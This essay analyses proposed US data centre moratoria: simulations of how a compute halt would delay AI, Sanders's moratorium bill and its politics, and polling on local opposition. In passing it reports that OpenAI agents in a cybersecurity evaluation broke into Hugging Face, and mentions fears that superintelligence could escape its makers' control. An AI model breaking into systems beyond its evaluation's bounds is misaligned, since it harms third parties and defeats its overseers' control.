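In March 2026, after Sanders announced his moratorium, LessWrong users argued about what would happen if everyone stopped building data centres. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, guessed that AI progress would continue at about a quarter of its former speed. One of the model's developers then used an unreleased version of the group's website to run the simulation with no growth in training compute or in experiment compute, which researchers use to test new methods.

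| | No halt | Halt from start of 2027 | Halt from start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder arrives | 2030 | 2039 | March 2031 |
| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | 1.33 years | Well over 5 years | About 4 years |

The run used the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and his colleagues would choose others. When a reader discussing the December 2025 version quoted a median of 2031 for the automated coder, one member of the project said his own date had moved from 2027 to 2029. The table therefore shows one person's forecast with and without a halt, and its dates are much less certain than they look.

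The developer also reconstructed the nine-year delay by hand, which makes it possible to see what it depends on:

1. Ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times as much research effort. The group based this on interviews and surveys. Experiment compute is growing about threefold a year, and the group expects that to slow to twofold by 2030. At those rates, compute multiplies research effort by between 1.3 and 1.55 each year.
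2. A hundred times as many programmers would only double research effort. The developer raised this to three times to allow for other research staff. The workforce is doubling every year and should slow to 1.5-fold growth by 2030, so people multiply effort by between 1.1 and 1.2 each year.
3. Taking 1.4 for compute and 1.15 for people, the share of growth in effort that comes from compute is ln 1.4 ÷ (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15), or about 70%.
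4. If compute stops growing, research effort keeps growing at about 30% of its former rate.

Slower growth in research effort takes years to have its full effect on algorithmic progress. According to the AI Futures Project, earlier forecasting models by Tom Davidson and by Epoch used a semi-endogenous growth model to convert research inputs into better software. In such a model, improvements get harder to find, so researchers need ever more effort to keep up the same pace. The developer's reasoning follows the same logic. On the day of the halt, researchers have as much compute as the day before, so algorithms improve as fast as ever. Over the following years, the pace falls towards 30% of what it would have been.

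The developer estimated that algorithms would improve at about half their normal speed, on average, over roughly the first twelve years. Training compute, the other source of progress, would stop growing. If each source had supplied about half of total progress, overall progress would fall to a quarter of its normal speed. Work that would have taken a little over three years from the start of 2027 would then take about twelve, finishing in 2039.

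Habryka reached the same figure with a simpler calculation. He thought that about half of algorithmic progress, perhaps a bit more, depends on scaling up hardware. Stopping that scaling would therefore remove half of all progress directly and half of the remainder indirectly, leaving a quarter. The two estimates are not independent, because both depend on judgements about how much researchers need compute, and the developer had read Habryka's guess. Another participant thought that even if all processor production worldwide ended, superhuman AI would take only 1.3 to 3 times as long to arrive.

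The 70% figure is fairly robust. Compute's share of the growth would still be about half if ten times the compute gave only 1.5 times the research effort, and nearly 80% if it gave four times the effort. The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that the relationship will hold for a decade, under conditions no AI company has worked in.

AI that does research could also change the result in either direction. It would make programming labour plentiful, so AI developers would depend less on growth in compute. But in the model, extra programming labour alone can raise research effort at most fifteenfold, because somebody still has to run the experiments. The model's developer thought these effects might roughly cancel out.

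### Why the date of a halt matters

If growth stops at the start of 2029 instead of 2027, the automated coder arrives only about a year late. A halt stops companies from getting more chips but lets them keep those they have. By 2029 they would have had two more years of rapid growth, and the automated coder would be only about 14 months away, so the slowdown in research wouldn't have time to build up. A government would have to take away existing chips to get a quick result. On the group's figures, cutting experiment compute to a tenth would immediately slow algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.5.

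The 2029 halt causes a much longer delay after the automated coder arrives than before. The time from the automated coder to superintelligence grows from 1.33 years to about four, which brings the total delay to superintelligence to almost four years. The model's developer thought this might be an underestimate, because the model ignores the help that AI would otherwise give in designing better hardware. Advocates who most fear the final period, when AI systems do much of the research themselves, may care more about those extra years than about when the automated coder arrives.

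The model's developers have since shortened their forecasts, which makes a halt at any given date less valuable. If they now expected the automated coder in March 2028, a halt at the start of 2027 would come 14 months before it, as the 2029 halt did in the original run, and might delay it by about a year. The delay would be far shorter than nine years but probably a little over one, because compute is growing faster now than the group expects it to grow in 2029, so a halt would remove more growth.

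The closer dangerous AI is, the less a halt in data centre construction can do to slow it, since developers may already have most of the compute they need. This is a problem for people who support a moratorium because they think dangerous AI is close. One sceptic on LessWrong argued that current chips are probably enough for AGI and that extra data centres matter only if AGI is a long way off. People who expect AGI later have more to gain from restricting compute, though they usually feel less urgency about doing so.

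### What a construction ban leaves running

A ban on building data centres would leave existing ones running. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that companies would put money into better research on the compute they have, or into power supplies for when construction resumes. It concludes that even a full year's national freeze might delay frontier AI by only "a matter of months".

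The AI Futures run keeps existing data centres in operation but assumes that no new compute is added anywhere. A construction ban would not achieve that. If it spared the sites already under construction, American capacity could still almost double. Companies could also replace old chips with faster ones in the same buildings, or rent capacity abroad.

If a national ban cut growth in compute from threefold to twofold for one year, compute would end the year a third lower than otherwise, or about four and a half months behind. If algorithms kept improving at their usual rate and contributed half of all progress, AI would be a little over two months behind. On the same assumptions, a complete freeze in compute for a year would delay AI by about six months. The post's estimate of a "matter of months" seems about right, though it includes no calculation.

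A longer ban would slow AI development more, and its effect would grow each year as sites already under construction opened and developers ran out of room for new chips. Opponents who judge a moratorium by its first year are therefore judging it when it would have the least effect. But the pressure to lift it would grow too, so supporters have to explain how it would last.

### Whether better algorithms would make up the difference

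As an example of how companies could get round a construction ban, ControlAI cites the cost of matching GPT-2, which has fallen almost 600-fold. Some of that fall came from cheaper and faster chips, so the figure overstates what better algorithms achieved alone. Even so, a few more reductions of that size would put today's frontier training within reach of small companies. One LessWrong participant expected a single machine to eventually do what now takes a data centre, and concluded that a ban would slow the race but not end it.

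Habryka did not dispute this for the long run, but he answered that researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Another participant said that if people had a finished recipe for superintelligence and ten years to study it, they would find a way to make it work in a single data centre, but that discovering the recipe there would be much harder. Karpathy's cheap version of GPT-2 fits this pattern. It came years after the original, when the field had already used enormous amounts of compute to learn what works.

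Research on past improvements gives some support to this reply. Researchers at MIT FutureTech compared LSTMs, an older design of neural network, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM on a small training run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and 26 times as efficient on a run thirty times larger. Extending the trend to 10<sup>23</sup> operations would give a gain of about 20,000 times, although an extrapolation that far beyond the data is unreliable. Some of the best ideas apparently help mainly at large scale. Researchers limited to small experiments might overlook these ideas, and would gain less from using them.

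Scarcity might also lead researchers to use computing power more efficiently. Critics of limits on compute fear that companies unable to scale up would put their best people on this problem, and perhaps discover methods that need no large data centre. That would weaken compute governance, which relies on dangerous AI needing equipment that governments can find.

Companies with less compute would probably try harder to use it efficiently, but they wouldn't necessarily progress faster than they do now. A participant in the same discussion observed that researchers today may sensibly waste compute to get results sooner. With less compute, they would learn less each month, even though they would learn more from each experiment. AI companies also already have strong reasons to look for efficiency gains, because greater efficiency lets even a company with plenty of chips train a better model.

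Developers can make a finished model more useful by giving it better instructions, tools and ways of checking its work. Much of this consists of text files and a few hundred lines of code. Testing these additions requires running the model, so if a construction ban caused a shortage of computing power, it would cause some delay, but much less than it would for training larger models.

A shortage of computing power could push companies towards a different kind of AI. Some people doubt that language models can lead to AGI and see the industry's spending on them as a useful distraction from approaches that might. A ban on data centres might end that distraction too soon. The obvious reply is that most alternatives would need large numbers of the same chips. This worry seems too speculative to decide anyone's position on a local data centre.

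### What happens when building resumes

A temporary ban on data centre construction could create risks after it ends. Researchers would continue to improve algorithms during the ban. When construction resumed, companies would apply several years of improvements to a sudden increase in compute, and capabilities could rise faster than anybody can test them. People in AI safety call this a capability overhang. A comment on *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* raises it as a reason to doubt the whole idea of a moratorium.

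Suppose that compute and algorithmic efficiency would each normally triple every year, and that a ban freezes compute for two years without slowing algorithms. Effective compute (the product of the two) would grow ninefold during the ban instead of 81-fold. To return to the original path a year after the ban ends, developers would have to increase their compute 27-fold in those twelve months, and they would need enough chips and electricity to do it.

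Chip factories could not produce such an increase on demand, so it could happen only if companies had stockpiled chips throughout the ban, or had prepared sites and power supplies in advance. Stored chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so companies would probably stockpile fewer than they would otherwise have installed. More likely, computing power would grow unusually fast for a while, but from a lower level, and would never quite catch up with where it would have been without the ban.

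That could still be dangerous, depending on when it happened. In the AI Futures run, the passage from automated coder to superintelligence takes four years or more because compute is limited. If a government lifted the ban just after the automated coder arrived, developers would get large amounts of new compute just when they could use it fastest. A moratorium with a fixed end date carries that risk because legislators would set the date without knowing when the automated coder will arrive. They could reduce the risk by letting capacity grow again at a limited rate, as one LessWrong participant suggested, or by making the end of the ban depend on safety conditions.

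### Whether China would catch up

Opponents of almost any restriction on American AI say that it would help China. The R Street Institute, a free-market policy group, makes this argument even against a one-year pause in a single state. Its *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* calls the pause a setback in the competition for "global technological supremacy". But if New York's pause would delay American developers by a week at most, a ban in one state is too small either to slow AI usefully or to help China much.

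A national ban would be more serious. The United States had about five times as much computing power as China in June 2025, according to a count of AI supercomputers. That lead has probably changed since, and one LessWrong participant expected it to have grown as more American data centres opened. Starting from the June 2025 figure, if American compute stood still, China would draw level in about 18 months if its compute tripled every year, or in about two years and four months if it only doubled. A complete American freeze of one year would leave the United States ahead in either case.

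China may not be able to grow that fast. A commenter on Purser's essay in Asterisk answers the China objection by saying that China is already trying as hard as it can to catch up in AI chips, and that experts think it is still years away. If so, an American moratorium would not make Chinese factories produce more. But it could free up chips that American companies had meant to buy. Export controls would determine whether Chinese companies could get them, which is why Masley would consider a national moratorium only alongside strict controls.

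Countries other than China would also gain if the United States slowed its own construction. American companies could build in the Gulf or in Asia instead, and Masley notes that this would put more of their training beyond the reach of American law.

*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that the lead matters because it is better for powerful AI to be developed in a country with a free press and an accountable government, by companies that employ researchers to make AI systems safe. This is less persuasive to people who expect any superintelligence to escape its makers' control, since they think it hardly matters which country loses control first. But they too have reason to want China included in a halt, because if only one country stopped, another would build superintelligence instead.

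Some supporters of an American ban think it would show other governments that the United States takes the danger seriously and make a treaty easier to reach. Others fear that China would see an opportunity and speed up. Both views are guesses about decisions in Beijing, and no American state has yet done anything large enough to test them.

### What people could do with the time

A delay makes AI safer only if somebody uses it well or the delay is valuable in itself. The LessWrong post asks what Sanders would do with the extra months and points out that they would not solve the job losses he warns about. But it also says that a moratorium of six to twelve months might push the most important decisions past the 2028 presidential election, to an administration that its author expects to handle them better.

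Safety researchers could use the time too, but critics of a pause doubt how much they would achieve. They argue that researchers learn to control AI by testing methods on real systems and correcting their mistakes, which they can't do with systems that don't exist yet. Critics first made this argument when people were proposing to stop at GPT-4. It is weaker now because researchers have much more powerful models and haven't finished studying them. A construction ban would leave those models running, although safety researchers would have to compete with everyone else in their company for scarcer compute.

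Legislators also need time, and existing moratoria show how they may use it. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that a pause works only if officials use it to gather data, increase transparency and bring legislators, companies and residents together. In New York, the state's environmental department is responsible for this work. Its findings may well improve data centres, but nobody has asked it to assess whether the AI running in them is safe.

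Some advocates think delaying AI is worthwhile in itself. One LessWrong participant, who expects AI eventually to replace people in every kind of work and probably to take control, compares delay to remission for a patient with terminal cancer. Even without a cure, the participant values the extra years because children alive today would get more of their lives. On that view, a worldwide halt would be very valuable, as would a late halt that might gain about a year, but there is no reason to spend months fighting for a state ban that would delay AI by 11 hours.

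## The bill to freeze construction until Congress passes AI safety law

Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. The bill would stop data centre construction nationwide until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions, beginning with a federal safety review of AI products. A national freeze could slow AI far more than any state ban. The bill is also the main attempt to combine opposing data centres with seeking regulation, because it would use the first to obtain the second. Some of its provisions are stricter than an ordinary construction ban, though others are surprisingly weak.

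### What the bill would stop

The bill begins with findings, which have no legal force but show what Sanders wants other legislators to worry about. He lists ten warnings of "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. Six are mainly about jobs, starting with Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs. The ninth warning, from AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, includes the only estimate of extinction risk, a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". A second list quotes experts and company heads who have called for regulation or a pause. Neither list mentions water or household electricity bills, the main issues in most local campaigns.

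The bill counts a site of any size as an AI data centre if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term the bill doesn't define. Any other site counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts (MW) and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack (a cabinet of servers) or cools its equipment with liquid. Both are features of modern AI hardware. Twenty megawatts would power at most 1,000 racks at 20 kilowatts each. New York's threshold for a site is 50 MW.

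The freeze is unusually broad. Construction or upgrading of AI data centres "may not commence or proceed", so developers would have to stop work already under way. "Upgrading" presumably includes putting faster chips into an existing building, though the bill doesn't define the word. Sanders's version is therefore closer than an ordinary construction ban to the complete halt that the AI Futures Project simulated.

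The Energy Department would enforce the bill. It could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines. The department would also publish a quarterly report with eleven kinds of information about each AI data centre, including its water use, noise and wages. The list does not include the number of chips at a site or whether anyone trains models there. That is a strange omission in a bill about AI safety, since compute governance depends on that information and inspectors would already have the right to visit. Congress could add both items with a short amendment.

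### What Congress would have to pass first

The freeze has no end date. It would last until Congress enacts one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, through policies that prevent job displacement and spread the companies' wealth
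- new or upgraded data centres do not raise consumers' electricity or other utility bills
- those data centres do not worsen climate change or harm the environment
- the communities they affect can approve or reject them
- they receive no government subsidy
- they create union jobs with prevailing wages and apprenticeships.

One of these laws must also expressly end the moratorium.

Safety advocates would gain most from the first condition, but review before release does not cover what a company does with a model while training or testing it. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the AI company Hugging Face the previous month. A company might also use a powerful model for its own research and never release it. Congress could therefore satisfy the condition as written and leave the most dangerous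 stage of development unregulated.

The bill is also meant to stop developers from moving abroad. From the day it became law, the Commerce Department would have to ban certain exports to any country without comparable laws. The ban would cover chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale. According to the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, this would end a global race to be first to build "an AI that destroys the planet".

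Probably no country would qualify at first, since the United States itself has no such laws. Britain and Japan would lose access along with China until they adopted comparable laws, possibly including requirements for union labour and local vetoes. The export ban has no end date, so it would continue after Congress lifted the freeze at home. American companies could still rent computing power from foreign data centres that already had their chips.

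### The bill's progress and its standing after the midterms

Sanders introduced the Senate bill alone. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), three months later, on 24 June, with nine co-sponsors. By the end of August it had 15 sponsors, all Democrats, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) showed no action since the bill's referral to committee. Heffernan (2026), in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile commentary published on a trading website, counts 20 co-sponsors by early November. With Ocasio-Cortez, they make up about a tenth of House Democrats.

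Frank Pallone of New Jersey could do more for the bill than most of its sponsors because he is the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the House version. He called for a national moratorium in June, but his party's leaders did not join him. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, said it was not a position he had "articulated at this moment", as Siegel and Portuondo reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said in July that his colleagues wanted data centres to pay their fair share but had not said "Don't build data centers".

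The midterms gave supporters more votes, though not nearly enough. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump, whose administration wants faster construction, could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They must also reintroduce the bill in January, because bills lapse at the end of each Congress.

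Some senior members support a moratorium anyway. On 17 November, Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Chellie Pingree of Maine joined two newly elected Democrats at a press conference to demand a national one, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which decides how bills reach the House floor. Pingree spoke about energy prices, the grid, and dirty air and water.

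Six days earlier, Josh Hawley of Missouri had become the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium, as Merino reported in *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (2026). His spokesperson said it should last until Congress guarantees that electricity rates won't rise. Hawley also worries about AI itself. He opened an investigation into OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). But he did not make safety a condition for ending his moratorium.

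Congress is more likely to begin with narrower measures. At least a dozen Democrats have proposed or endorsed a ban on data centres on public land, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, has drafted a tax on data centre revenue, one of several proposals in Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). But the Senate has also passed a bill on energy permits that would speed up data centres on federal land, according to House Democrats quoted in Common Dreams' *Key House Committee Democrats Urge No Vote*, though one of the bill's Democratic sponsors dismisses their concerns as "ghost stories".

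### How a freeze could put pressure on AI companies

If Congress rejects an AI safety bill today, AI companies carry on as before, so they lose nothing by blocking proposals they dislike. Under the moratorium, they couldn't add new capacity until a law passed. They would then have a reason to ask Congress for regulation, even if they lobbied to keep it mild. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight*, an essay from April 2026, makes the same case from the left, describing a moratorium as "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control of AI rather than as the goal itself.

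Pallone hopes the threat of a moratorium will be enough. He told Siegel in July that he would first seek "federal guardrails" and turn to a moratorium if he couldn't get them. His staff had spent four months meeting companies, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. But the guardrails Siegel lists in *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (2026) are pollution rules, siting standards and protection for electricity customers, so companies could accept all of them and still build the same AI systems.

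The threat of a freeze has to be fairly credible before it persuades an AI company to accept a safety law. Suppose, with invented figures, that the law would cost the company $5 billion and a freeze would cost it $2 billion a month. If a freeze is already in force and likely to last more than two and a half months, the company is better off accepting the law. If the freeze is only a threat, with a 10% chance of happening and lasting a year, its expected cost is $2.4 billion, so the company is better off fighting the law. It would accept the law only if it thought the chance of a year-long freeze was above about 21%. With Trump in office until January 2029, the chance of a national freeze is probably lower than that.

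Investors do seem to take the general threat seriously. After the midterms, worries about new restrictions, including construction pauses, contributed to a large sell-off of AI-related shares, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*. Investors may have been more worried about the states than about Congress, since governors can impose pauses, as New York's did in July. An advocate who finds the bargaining argument convincing might therefore get further by asking a governor to add a safety condition to a state pause than by lobbying for the Sanders bill.

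So far, companies and politicians have responded to the backlash mostly with offers about electricity costs. Mother Jones reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google signed a non-binding agreement at the White House in March to pay the full cost of their data centres' energy. A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would make states consider similar rules, and Trump said he would sign it, though Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version. These offers suggest that public anger can win concessions, and that the concessions will match what most of the angry people asked for.

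### How the bargain could fail

Congress could end the freeze without passing a strong safety law. A later Congress could repeal the whole law whether or not anyone had met its conditions. The bill also appoints nobody to judge whether a new safety law is strong enough, so in practice the freeze would end when Congress passed a law declaring it over. Companies would compare the cost of a strong safety law with the cost of waiting for a friendlier majority, and many would wait.

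A weak law might be worse for AI safety than no deal. Suppose Congress passed a law that ended the moratorium and created a federal review that approved nearly every product. Construction would resume, safety advocates would have used up their leverage, and many legislators would consider AI dealt with. The risk is greatest if the deciding votes come from people like Hawley, who have set a condition unrelated to safety. Companies can meet it by paying for power plants, which is expensive but doesn't change how they train models.

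If Congress passed no law, the freeze would continue. That might satisfy advocates who want AI slowed as much as possible, as well as residents who never wanted a data centre nearby. But this weakens the bargain, because companies have little reason to accept a safety law if they suspect that the other side will keep the freeze anyway. Supporters would have to convince companies that they would vote to resume construction.

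For the bill to work, the freeze must also hurt the companies with the most influence over legislation, and it might not hurt them much. A large AI company would keep its existing data centres while newer rivals could build none, and scarcity would let it charge more for computing power. It might be willing to tolerate the freeze for a long time.

### Purser's objections and the replies

Nat Purser, who shares many of Sanders's worries about AI, objects in Asterisk that the bill is a "progressive policy grab bag". She thinks bundling safety with jobs and electricity bills makes Congress less likely to deal with any of them. One reader replied that Purser had judged Sanders by an old press release, and that the bill itself opens with quotations about job losses and extinction. The reader also thought Sanders would give up the labour and environmental conditions before the safety ones. Purser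 accepted that the findings lead with extinction risk, which conceded more than she had to, since Hinton comes ninth in them. But she answered that the parts with legal effect give just as much weight to labour and resources.

She is right about those parts, since only the first of the seven conditions concerns the safety of AI systems. But a coalition may require a mixture like this. Food & Water Watch, an environmental organisation, advised Sanders's office on the moratorium even though the bill put the group's own concerns second. Its policy director, Mitch Jones, said it made sense to him that the bill would focus mainly on the dangers of AI itself.

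Purser also considers the definition of an AI data centre too broad, because ordinary cloud and business data centres can exceed 20 megawatts and 20 kilowatts per rack. Sites with liquid cooling can qualify without meeting the rack threshold, which broadens the definition further. The objection is sound, but a definition based on a site's purpose would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can measure a building's power supply, but a developer could say a site was for video streaming and later use it for AI. A higher power threshold would exclude many ordinary data centres and still cover the campuses that train frontier models.

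She also objects that companies would build abroad. She points to the Gulf, where governments see AI as a successor to oil, and cites a projection that data centre capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years. The projected 3.3 GW is less than a tenth of the 38 GW that American developers started building in the last twelve months, so the Gulf could not quickly replace what a national freeze would stop. A freeze would presumably make the region grow faster than projected, but the export ban would keep American chips out of new sites there.

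The same reader thought that the export controls made the proposal "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". Purser agreed that it would slow AI at least marginally if it could pass. But she argued that the United States has a limited and shrinking lead in advanced chips, and should use it to obtain international cooperation on AI safety, not waste it on asking other countries to adopt American labour and environmental priorities. This seems too broad a use of chip controls even for someone who supports the freeze, because an ally could have excellent AI safety laws and still fail the test over union jobs.

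In September, Sanders introduced a separate bill that is much closer to a pause. The bill, which has a House version from Greg Casar of Texas, would permanently ban superintelligence. Heffernan says it would also halt work on any AI system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until a new federal department issues safety rules. The bill would regulate AI directly, as Purser wanted, but it goes far beyond anything she proposed.

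That second bill also partly answers her question about what Congress would do with the time. The moratorium bill calls for safety laws but sets up no commission to draft them and funds no research. Even Maine's vetoed bill would have created a council to evaluate data centre proposals. Purser wants Congress to build expertise now and to help displaced workers through better unemployment insurance and training in skilled trades, none of which requires a freeze.

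Purser expects the bill's main effects to be indirect, since it is unlikely to pass. It could tie AI safety to the left, or it could push Republicans to think harder about governing AI. A reader of her essay saw an opportunity to bring AI safety advocates and data centre opponents "together in the same room". There are some signs of such cooperation in Congress. After the election, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and Casar endorsed her post. But both already favoured strict regulation, and Hawley's and Pallone's demands show that politicians can adopt the moratorium without the safety conditions.

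### A national pause and permanent oversight

The AI Now Institute wants a national moratorium partly because a new data centre can raise electricity bills for every customer of the same utility, including people in towns that had no say in approving it. The institute cites Sanders's bill as a strong example, although the institute asks for a time limit and the bill has none.

Sanders's bill also calls for any federal rules in such a law to leave stricter state and local rules on data centres in force. It doesn't protect state AI laws from pre-emption, which is when federal law overrides state law. Companies could therefore offer to accept a mild federal review if Congress cancelled those laws in return. Safety advocates who support the bill would do well to ask for a clause that protects state AI laws too.

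Brookings doubts that moratoria solve much by themselves. Data centres need supervision for as long as they operate, so its July commentary recommends audits or reporting requirements, agreements that secure benefits for local residents, and enforceable limits on what electricity customers pay. It also notes that estimates of environmental effects vary greatly because companies keep the relevant data private. The quarterly reports in Sanders's bill would help with that, and Congress could require them without stopping construction.

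The second of Jacobin's April essays, *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, calls the moratorium a "massive strategic blunder for the Left". Both essays support public control of AI, but they disagree about whether stopping construction would help. The second predicts that a moratorium would concentrate wealth further, the opposite of what its supporters want. That could happen if scarcity made existing data centres more valuable to the companies that own them. Sanders's ban on upgrades would stop those companies from installing faster chips in them, but they would still own most of the country's computing power.

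## Whether data centre protests win support for AI safety

The protests could help AI safety even if they never stop an important data centre, because some protesters might go on to support laws regulating AI. But the evidence that Americans dislike data centres is much stronger than the evidence that this dislike leads them to support AI safety. Several groups that now work on both causes started with AI, and PauseAI's sharpest rise in recruitment followed a warning from an AI researcher.

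### Why the protests look like a source of support

Waging Nonviolence points out that the developer of a data centre needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, and that elected officials can refuse them. Local officials hold no such hearings before a company trains a frontier model. Seattle became the largest American city to adopt a moratorium on data centres after residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails.

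Residents don't have this power everywhere. A reader from West Virginia wrote in reply to the same article that a 2025 state law had taken the decision away from town councils and county commissions. Ireland's government also used legislation to let large applications bypass local councils.

Data centres are also visible. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, calls them a "very physical, concrete object of protest" in a Guardian article that Formosa Deportiva republished. They bring together people who usually vote against each other. The more than 30 people who protested against a planned data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in July 2026 included Democrats, Republicans and people who had issues with both parties, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

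But voters in both parties also worry about AI itself. Transformer cites a 2025 Pew Research Center poll in which 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. In another poll, from the AI Policy Institute, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted regulatory guardrails. AI safety advocates therefore don't need to oppose data centres to find Republicans who agree with them, but the protests do offer people who care enough to march in the rain.

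### What opponents say they object to

Waging Nonviolence reports that in a national Gallup poll of Americans in 2026, 71% opposed an AI data centre in their local area, 48% strongly, while only 53% opposed living near a nuclear power plant. When Gallup asked why they opposed data centres, people most often mentioned the environment (including water, energy, land use, noise and air pollution) and the lack of community consent.

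Heatmap's polling gives similar totals, and Food & Water Watch cites them in *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026) to support its campaign. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June found even less enthusiasm when it asked about data centres for the AI projects of companies such as Meta and Amazon. Pew asked instead about the effects of data centres.

| Pollster | Subject of the question | Result |
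|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | An AI data centre in the local area | 71% opposed |
| Heatmap, by June 2026 | New data centres near home | 70% opposed |
| Heatmap, by June 2026 | A national moratorium | 61% in favour |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | A local data centre for technology companies' AI projects | 14% in favour |
| Pew, 2026 | Effect on the environment | 39% negative, 4% positive |
| Pew, 2026 | Effect on home energy costs | 38% negative, 6% positive |
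| Pew, 2026 | Effect on quality of life nearby | 30% negative, 6% positive |

Survey results depend partly on who asks and how. Airedale by Modine, which makes cooling equipment for data centres, reported in 2025 that 45% of respondents expected data centres to have a positive effect on their community and 19% a negative one.

About 70% of Americans oppose a local data centre, but for each of these harms, at most 39% told Pew that data centres cause it. Different people presumably object to different harms. Others may not want a huge building nearby, or may have a reason that these questions didn't cover, such as dislike of AI.

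Online arguments give a more detailed picture. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, collected 798 Reddit posts about data centres and more than 100,000 comments, up to January 2026. They used a language model to label each post as for, against or neither, and to explain each label in a sentence or two. Other software then grouped the 243 opposing posts by those explanations:

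| Main theme of the post | Share of opposing posts |
|---|---|
| Use of scarce resources, such as water and electricity | 42.8% |
| Contested siting and secrecy | 34.2% |
| Political opposition, including calls for a pause | 12.8% |
| Who benefits and who pays | 8.2% |
| No clear group | 2.1% |

Fear of AI does not appear as a theme, but the method may have hidden some of it. Koyama and colleagues told the model to count a post as opposed if it raised concerns about resources, costs or health. They gave it no similar rule for posts about dangerous AI, so it could have labelled some of those as neither for nor against, as it did more than half of the collection. The software also put each post in only one group, so a post mainly about water that also mentioned AI would count only as a post about water. Reddit users aren't a representative sample of residents, and the data ends before Sanders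 introduced his bill.

The posts about siting, secrecy and who pays add up to 42.4%, almost exactly the share about resources. These complaints are about companies and officials making decisions without asking the people affected, and an AI safety advocate could make the same complaint about frontier models without mentioning water. Jason Hausenloy leads policy at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and lobbying organisation. Speaking to Transformer in a personal capacity, he made the connection: "We don't want the elite to go and make all these decisions."

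### Whether the anger is really about AI

Vox interpreted the backlash against data centres as an expression of a wider dread of AI. A LessWrong user similarly argued that people have focused on data centres because that is where they have the most power. The user thought people were most concerned about losing their jobs, followed by the power of technology billionaires and then the environmental effects of data centres. The user ranked worries about art, children, education and fake videos lower.

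Masley thinks the anger is mostly about data centres themselves. He notes that when Heatmap let opponents explain their views at length in their own words, very few wrote anything that fit what he calls the AI safety worldview. He also points to years of media coverage of local environmental and economic harms, much of which he considers misleading. Reading for years that data centres drain wells would be enough to make people oppose them, without any hidden motive.

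Masley's evidence is good on the point that matters most to AI safety advocates, because respondents answered in their own words and could have mentioned extinction or loss of control if either was on their minds. They might have kept such fears to themselves at a zoning hearing, since a council can act on noise more easily than on extinction, but they had less reason to hold back in a survey.

It is weaker evidence against Vox, since people who dread AI because it may take their job, or who hate what it does to art, would not be counted as supporters of AI safety. A pollster could test Vox's view more directly by asking half of a sample about a data centre for AI and the other half about an identical building for banking and video streaming. If far fewer people objected to the second building, Vox would have the better case.

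Even then, AI safety groups would have more persuading to do. A person who fears unemployment may want retraining or a tax on AI companies, and may have no opinion about whether governments should test frontier models. Protesters who dislike AI would be easier to win over than those concerned only about water, but they would not necessarily support a particular law.

### Which arguments get people to act

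Social Change Lab's trial of 11 arguments about AI may explain why campaigners focus on data centres. Waging Nonviolence reports that AI's environmental effects were the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses, which people mention most often without prompting, ranked much lower, and human extinction came last. Anger was more closely associated with action than fear.

A test of messages on 1,063 people also found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people, and this held in every demographic group. Unlike in the other experiment, messages about jobs and children had the most potential. The results for jobs may differ because the two experiments used different messages. Both measured what people said after reading an argument, and saying something is easier than going to a meeting. Social Change Lab reported its own results, in an article that urges funders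 to support data centre campaigns.

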